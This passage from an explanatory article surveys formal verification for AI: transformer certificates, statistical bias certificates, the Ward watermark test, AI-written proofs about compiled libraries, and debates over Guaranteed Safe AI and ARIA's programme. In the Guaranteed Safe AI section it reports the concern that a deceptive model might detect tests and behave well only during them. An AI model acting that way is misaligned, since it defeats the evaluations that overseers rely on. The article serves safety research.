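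The lab addressed both operations in *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021), by Gregory Bonaert, Dimitar Dimitrov, Maximilian Baader and Vechev. Their verifier, DeepT, uses an extended zonotope that can also describe changes limited by their total or Euclidean size. In tests on networks of 3 to 12 layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, DeepT certified average radii up to 28 times larger than those certified by the best earlier method. These networks were far smaller than the chatbots that followed and chose between only two labels.

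Depth was still a problem five years later. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that findings about a network's inner workings hold throughout a neighbourhood of an input. Its test network has four layers, takes four tokens as input and represents each with eight numbers. When the verifier passed zonotopes through one layer after another, it could prove only 12.5 percent of one kind of finding at layer 2 and none at layer 3, even for changes of at most 0.005. Approximating the earlier layers by a single linear map avoided this drop, and the success rate came within 7.5 percentage points of the limit set by random sampling and attacks.

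A frontier model has at least billions of weights and may read many thousands of tokens at once. Nobody has published a direct certificate of this kind for such a model.

### Small changes to a text

Researchers often define a small change to a text as a small shift in its tokens' embeddings. This is mathematically convenient, but the region around an embedding may contain no other token, so the certificate may cover no actual text besides the original.

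Synonym substitutions are more realistic. If each of 20 words has four synonyms, there are 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence. DeepT could enclose all versions of a sentence at once, and it certified many long sequences this way. The lab estimated that trying every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. These certificates do not cover paraphrases or added sentences, such as those used in prompt injection.

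The desired output is also harder to describe. A sentiment classifier should give the same label when "film" is replaced with "movie", but a chatbot may give two differently worded answers that are equally good. Requiring its output never to change would be too strict, and a looser property has to specify which changes are acceptable.

### Harm as a formal property

Even strong supporters of formal guarantees acknowledge this difficulty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, such as who follows it and what else they do, so a definition of harm needs a detailed model of those facts. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from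 a network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. A rule against lying raises similar problems.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the obstacles are fundamental as well as practical. Young shows that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own output, are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. NP-completeness alone does not rule out useful proofs. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is also NP-complete, but branch-and-bound settles many practical cases. The missing definition is a more serious obstacle because extra computing time cannot supply it.

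### Statistical certificates

Gagandeep Singh's group in Illinois has certified large language models without analysing their weights. In work on bias that began to appear in 2024, Isha Chaudhary, Singh and colleagues define a probability distribution over prompts. In one distribution, random text precedes questions that differ only in the group of people they mention. The researchers draw a sample, check the answers for bias and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate over the whole distribution. Related work from the group applies the same approach to questions that a program builds from a database of linked facts.

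The calculation treats each sampled case as an independent draw with the same unknown failure rate *p*. If none of *n* cases fails, a standard 95 percent interval for *p* runs from 0 to

$$1 - 0.025^{1/n}.$$

If none of 250 cases fail, the upper end of the confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1.5 percent. If 5 of 100 cases fail, the interval runs from 1.6 to 11.3 percent. The model's size doesn't affect the calculation, and a company can keep the weights secret.

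The certificate is close to an ordinary evaluation, but improves on one by defining the population of prompts exactly and giving an interval that is valid even for small samples. Like any evaluation, it provides little assurance against an attacker, who can search for a rare failure and then use it every time. It also depends on the program or person that judges whether an answer is biased.

### Ward

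The lab's Ward test provides a narrower guarantee about whether a system has used a particular collection of documents. Many chatbots search a store of documents and paste the relevant passages into the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. A publisher may suspect that its articles are in such a store but have no access to it.

In 2024, Jovanović, Staab, Baader and Vechev proposed Ward, a method for publishers to check whether a chatbot retrieves their documents. The publisher has a language model rewrite the documents with a red-green watermark based on a secret key. If a chatbot later retrieves the rewritten documents, some of the watermark survives in its answers. To check for it, the publisher asks the chatbot questions about the documents and counts the green tokens in its answers.

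The surviving pattern can be detected even when it is faint. Suppose 30 percent of the tokens in the answers are green, where chance would give 25 percent. By the usual watermark formula, about 720 tokens are enough for a test that allows one false alarm in 1,000, so eight answers of 100 tokens each would be sufficient.

The guarantee is that if the chatbot had no access to the watermarked text, the probability of a false accusation stays below the chosen level, whatever model it uses. A negative result doesn't clear the operator, because paraphrasing may have weakened the pattern. A positive result doesn't show how the documents got there, which could have been through a licensed copy. Ward works because the publisher creates the pattern and therefore knows exactly what chance would produce without it, but there is no comparable baseline for harmlessness.

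### Proofs about compiled code

Ordinary software is much better suited to proofs than frontier models are, because its instructions have exact meanings. So do some important failures, such as writing outside the memory a program is allowed to use. Type-constrained decoding already gives a modest guarantee about code as a model writes it, and a full proof can cover what the finished program does.

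*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in compiled form. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software.

A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes arbitrary data to the library being tested. A fuzzer looks for inputs that crash this program, but Claude had to prove that no input below 64 megabytes could. The number of inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check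 that programmers build into their code).

The proofs total 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Nobody has to read them, because the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), put the average at about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Trying to prove the code safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

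The guarantee covers only code reachable from 239 entry points. It also mostly concerns crashes, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file could pass. For one component, the zlib code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for the format.

The proofs also apply to a mathematical model of a Linux system with a RISC-V processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library. Code compiled for those machines is a different sequence of instructions and needs its own proof.

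Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, published such a proof for one x86 program eight days later. The routine that compares two pieces of text illustrates the difficulty. The simple version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, including 4 branches, while the optimised version that the standard library selected on the team's x86 machine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The theorem assumes one specific processor, among other conditions. It also allows the program to crash before its main part begins, though it restricts what the program may do until then.

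### Errors outside the proof

A checked proof can be correct while the running program still fails. *Who Watches the Watchers* (kirancodes.me) describes using Claude to attack a version of zlib that other people had verified in Lean. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program more than 105 million times in about 19 hours. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that the verified code had no memory errors. Claude found two bugs, both outside the scope of the proofs. One was a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

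That was a fault in the foundations. A poorly chosen theorem can be harder to notice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a test of programs that translate informal mathematics into Lean. The input contained a deliberate mistake:

$$3^x = 5, \quad\text{so}\quad 3^{x+2} = 51.$$

The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. In another cited study, an agent's formal statements compiled 89.5 percent of the time but matched the original meaning only 60.5 percent of the time.

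The formal model of the program can also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, describe tests in which language models wrote formal descriptions of real distributed systems. The descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code. In one case, Claude essentially reproduced a description from a well-known paper instead of describing the program it was given.

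A mechanical translator reduces this risk because people can check its rules once and use it for many programs. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) use such tools to translate production cryptographic code into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar approach, in which agents write the proofs and people concentrate on whether the formal statements match the published standards. The first release covers two algorithms in test versions of Windows.

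Cryptography suits this approach because it has precise public standards. Ordinary business applications usually have none, so somebody has to define correct behaviour before a prover can start.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. In their proposal, a world model describes mathematically what the system's actions would cause, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier can produce a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

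Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities that the proof must cover, so the world model does not have to predict everything. An image certificate treats pixel changes in the same way. Suppose a pedestrian stands six metres from a road and can move at no more than two metres per second. The pedestrian needs at least three seconds to reach the road, so a car that can always stop within 2.5 seconds will have stopped by then, whatever the pedestrian decides to do.

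They mainly argue that tests cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems, because testers may miss a failure and a deceptive model may detect a test and behave well only during it. They compare this with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

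They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. Uncertainty about the model can be part of the guarantee. If a plan has *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each one, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million per step gives 99.9 percent, but one in a thousand gives 37 percent. The formula is therefore only as useful as the estimate of ε, which has to come from empirical evidence.

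### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), considers the modelling the main obstacle. Dickson's example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified properties of its landing software but did not prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for some 20 percent of the failure risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

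Proofs about biology are harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation of the body would also need starting data, and mapping one millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Finally, a buyer who receives a proof about a machine can't easily check that the machine they were given matches the one in the proof.

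A reader's reply, published with the essay, objects that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the one being made. Dalrymple and colleagues also had narrower goals, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Proving this requires no simulation of a body, because it is a property of the machine and its software. The guarantee also protects against less, because a new pathogen would not be on the list.

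In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticises, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. He argues that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. An untrusted AI could then supply a design and a proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design.

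Another participant accepts this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on other systems. One can prove that a program never overflows its memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require a description of that server and of everything else the program might contact. This objection seems the strongest in the exchange, since it applies even where every part is software with exact rules. A frontier model that can send e-mail and write code affects many systems that their owners have never formally described.

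Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI that could carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must predict the world well, so sufficiently good world models must be possible. But such an AI could correct its mistakes as it went along, and its plan would need to work only once. A safety proof requires more of a world model, because it has to hold for every outcome the model allows.

Max Tegmark, Omohundro's co-author on an earlier proposal, would also apply the proof to something other than the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes an automated method that converted the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers into a Python program, then proved the program correct for all numbers. If this worked for larger systems, people could run the program instead of the network. Tegmark calls addition a toy example, and nobody knows whether most of what a frontier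 model does can be written as a short program.

Tegmark would ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as drug regulators refuse untested medicines. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who limited themselves to verified tools would lose ground to competitors building general systems.

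### ARIA's change of plan

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. Its organisers hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

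In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its plan to fund a team to train specialised models because each new frontier model had been more capable than expected. Frontier models would therefore probably gain the necessary skills without public money. The £18 million for that work went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

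ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says the programme then made more cuts, dropping a planned funding round for physical applications and turning to cybersecurity. The original plan supposed that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can download a similar model and run it without one. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

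Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. By December 2026, it was providing £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes eight-week sprints, which let teams set more ambitious goals as the models improve.

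The change brings ARIA closer to Dickson, who had recommended more verification of code and doubted the rest. But ARIA's reasons are the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, and neither shows that good world models are impossible. It still intends its tools to handle physical systems eventually. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme aims to help people write and check them.

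### What cheap proofs change

Until recently, most engineers saw verification as a specialist's tool. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new interest mainly to AI coding, because people no longer understand all the code that agents write for them and the same agents make proofs easier to produce. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that verification has become mainstream but warns that people mean very different things when they call a system verified.

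A presentation from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify part of a programming language for smart contracts. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines. Sergey still had to supply the new proof ideas. Later models needed less help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in under two weeks. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement, which was possible because Lean's mathematical library already contained that statement.

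These savings do little for the certificates the SRI Lab is known for. The main difficulties there were loose bounds, long computation and the accuracy that networks lost in certified training, not human labour, because programs had always produced the proofs automatically. A language model that writes Lean fluently does not narrow IBP's intervals, and the limit theorems also apply to its proofs about those intervals.

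AI could help more where a proof depends on finding the right mathematical object. Suppose a controller multiplies the error *x* in a machine's position by 0.8 at every step. The function *V*(*x*) = *x*<sup>2</sup> then falls to 0.64 of its previous value each time, which proves that the error approaches zero. For a neural controller, such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so Ammann plans to have AI search for it and a small trusted program verify it. The method requires a precise goal, such as an error of zero, so it suits a power grid better than a chatbot.

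In 2022, a serious formal proof about a real program usually took months or years. By late 2026, AI could write proofs for more than a hundred libraries in one project, and demand for proofs had grown because attackers were also using AI. The lab's knowledge of program analysis is useful for this work, both in translating code into formal models and in stating what secure code must never do. BaxBench can show that a web application resists a prepared set of exploits, while a proof could cover every request within a stated model of the server.

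AI models have quickly become better at helping with proofs, which is a reason to return to formal guarantees, though more for code than for neural networks. The lab's members hardly had this reason when they moved away from verification. Even Dalrymple, who had planned a research programme around AI-assisted proofs, did not expect the models to improve so quickly.
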